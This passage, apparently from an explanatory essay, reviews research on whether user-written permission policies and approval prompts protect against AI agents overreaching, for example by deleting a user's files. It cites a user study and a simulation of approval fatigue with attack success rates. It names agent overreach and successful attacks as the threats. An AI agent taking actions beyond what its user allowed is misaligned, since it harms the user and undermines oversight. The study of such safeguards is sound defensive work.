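Writing one's own rules doesn't solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote a permission policy with two other groups. The policy group blocked less overreach than either, but only the difference from ordinary case-by-case approval was statistically significant. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the policy group, users had approved 133 by hand after their rules triggered a prompt as written. An ask rule for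 `rm` would protect the programmer's folder while she is out getting coffee, but she might approve the deletion when she comes back.

Asking less often has its own cost. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which every prompt made the next careless approval more likely:

| When the gateway asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About every action | 35% |
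| Only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

In the last row, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy had stopped asking about. The selective policy nearly eliminated approvals given out of fatigue, but most of those actions then went ahead without the user being asked. The figures and the ranking of the policies depend on how quickly people tire, which the researchers had to assume. A signed approval on the phone therefore suits rare, high-stakes actions, such as a first payment to a new account. For everyday commands, a sandbox can limit the damage without using up the attention the user will need for that payment.
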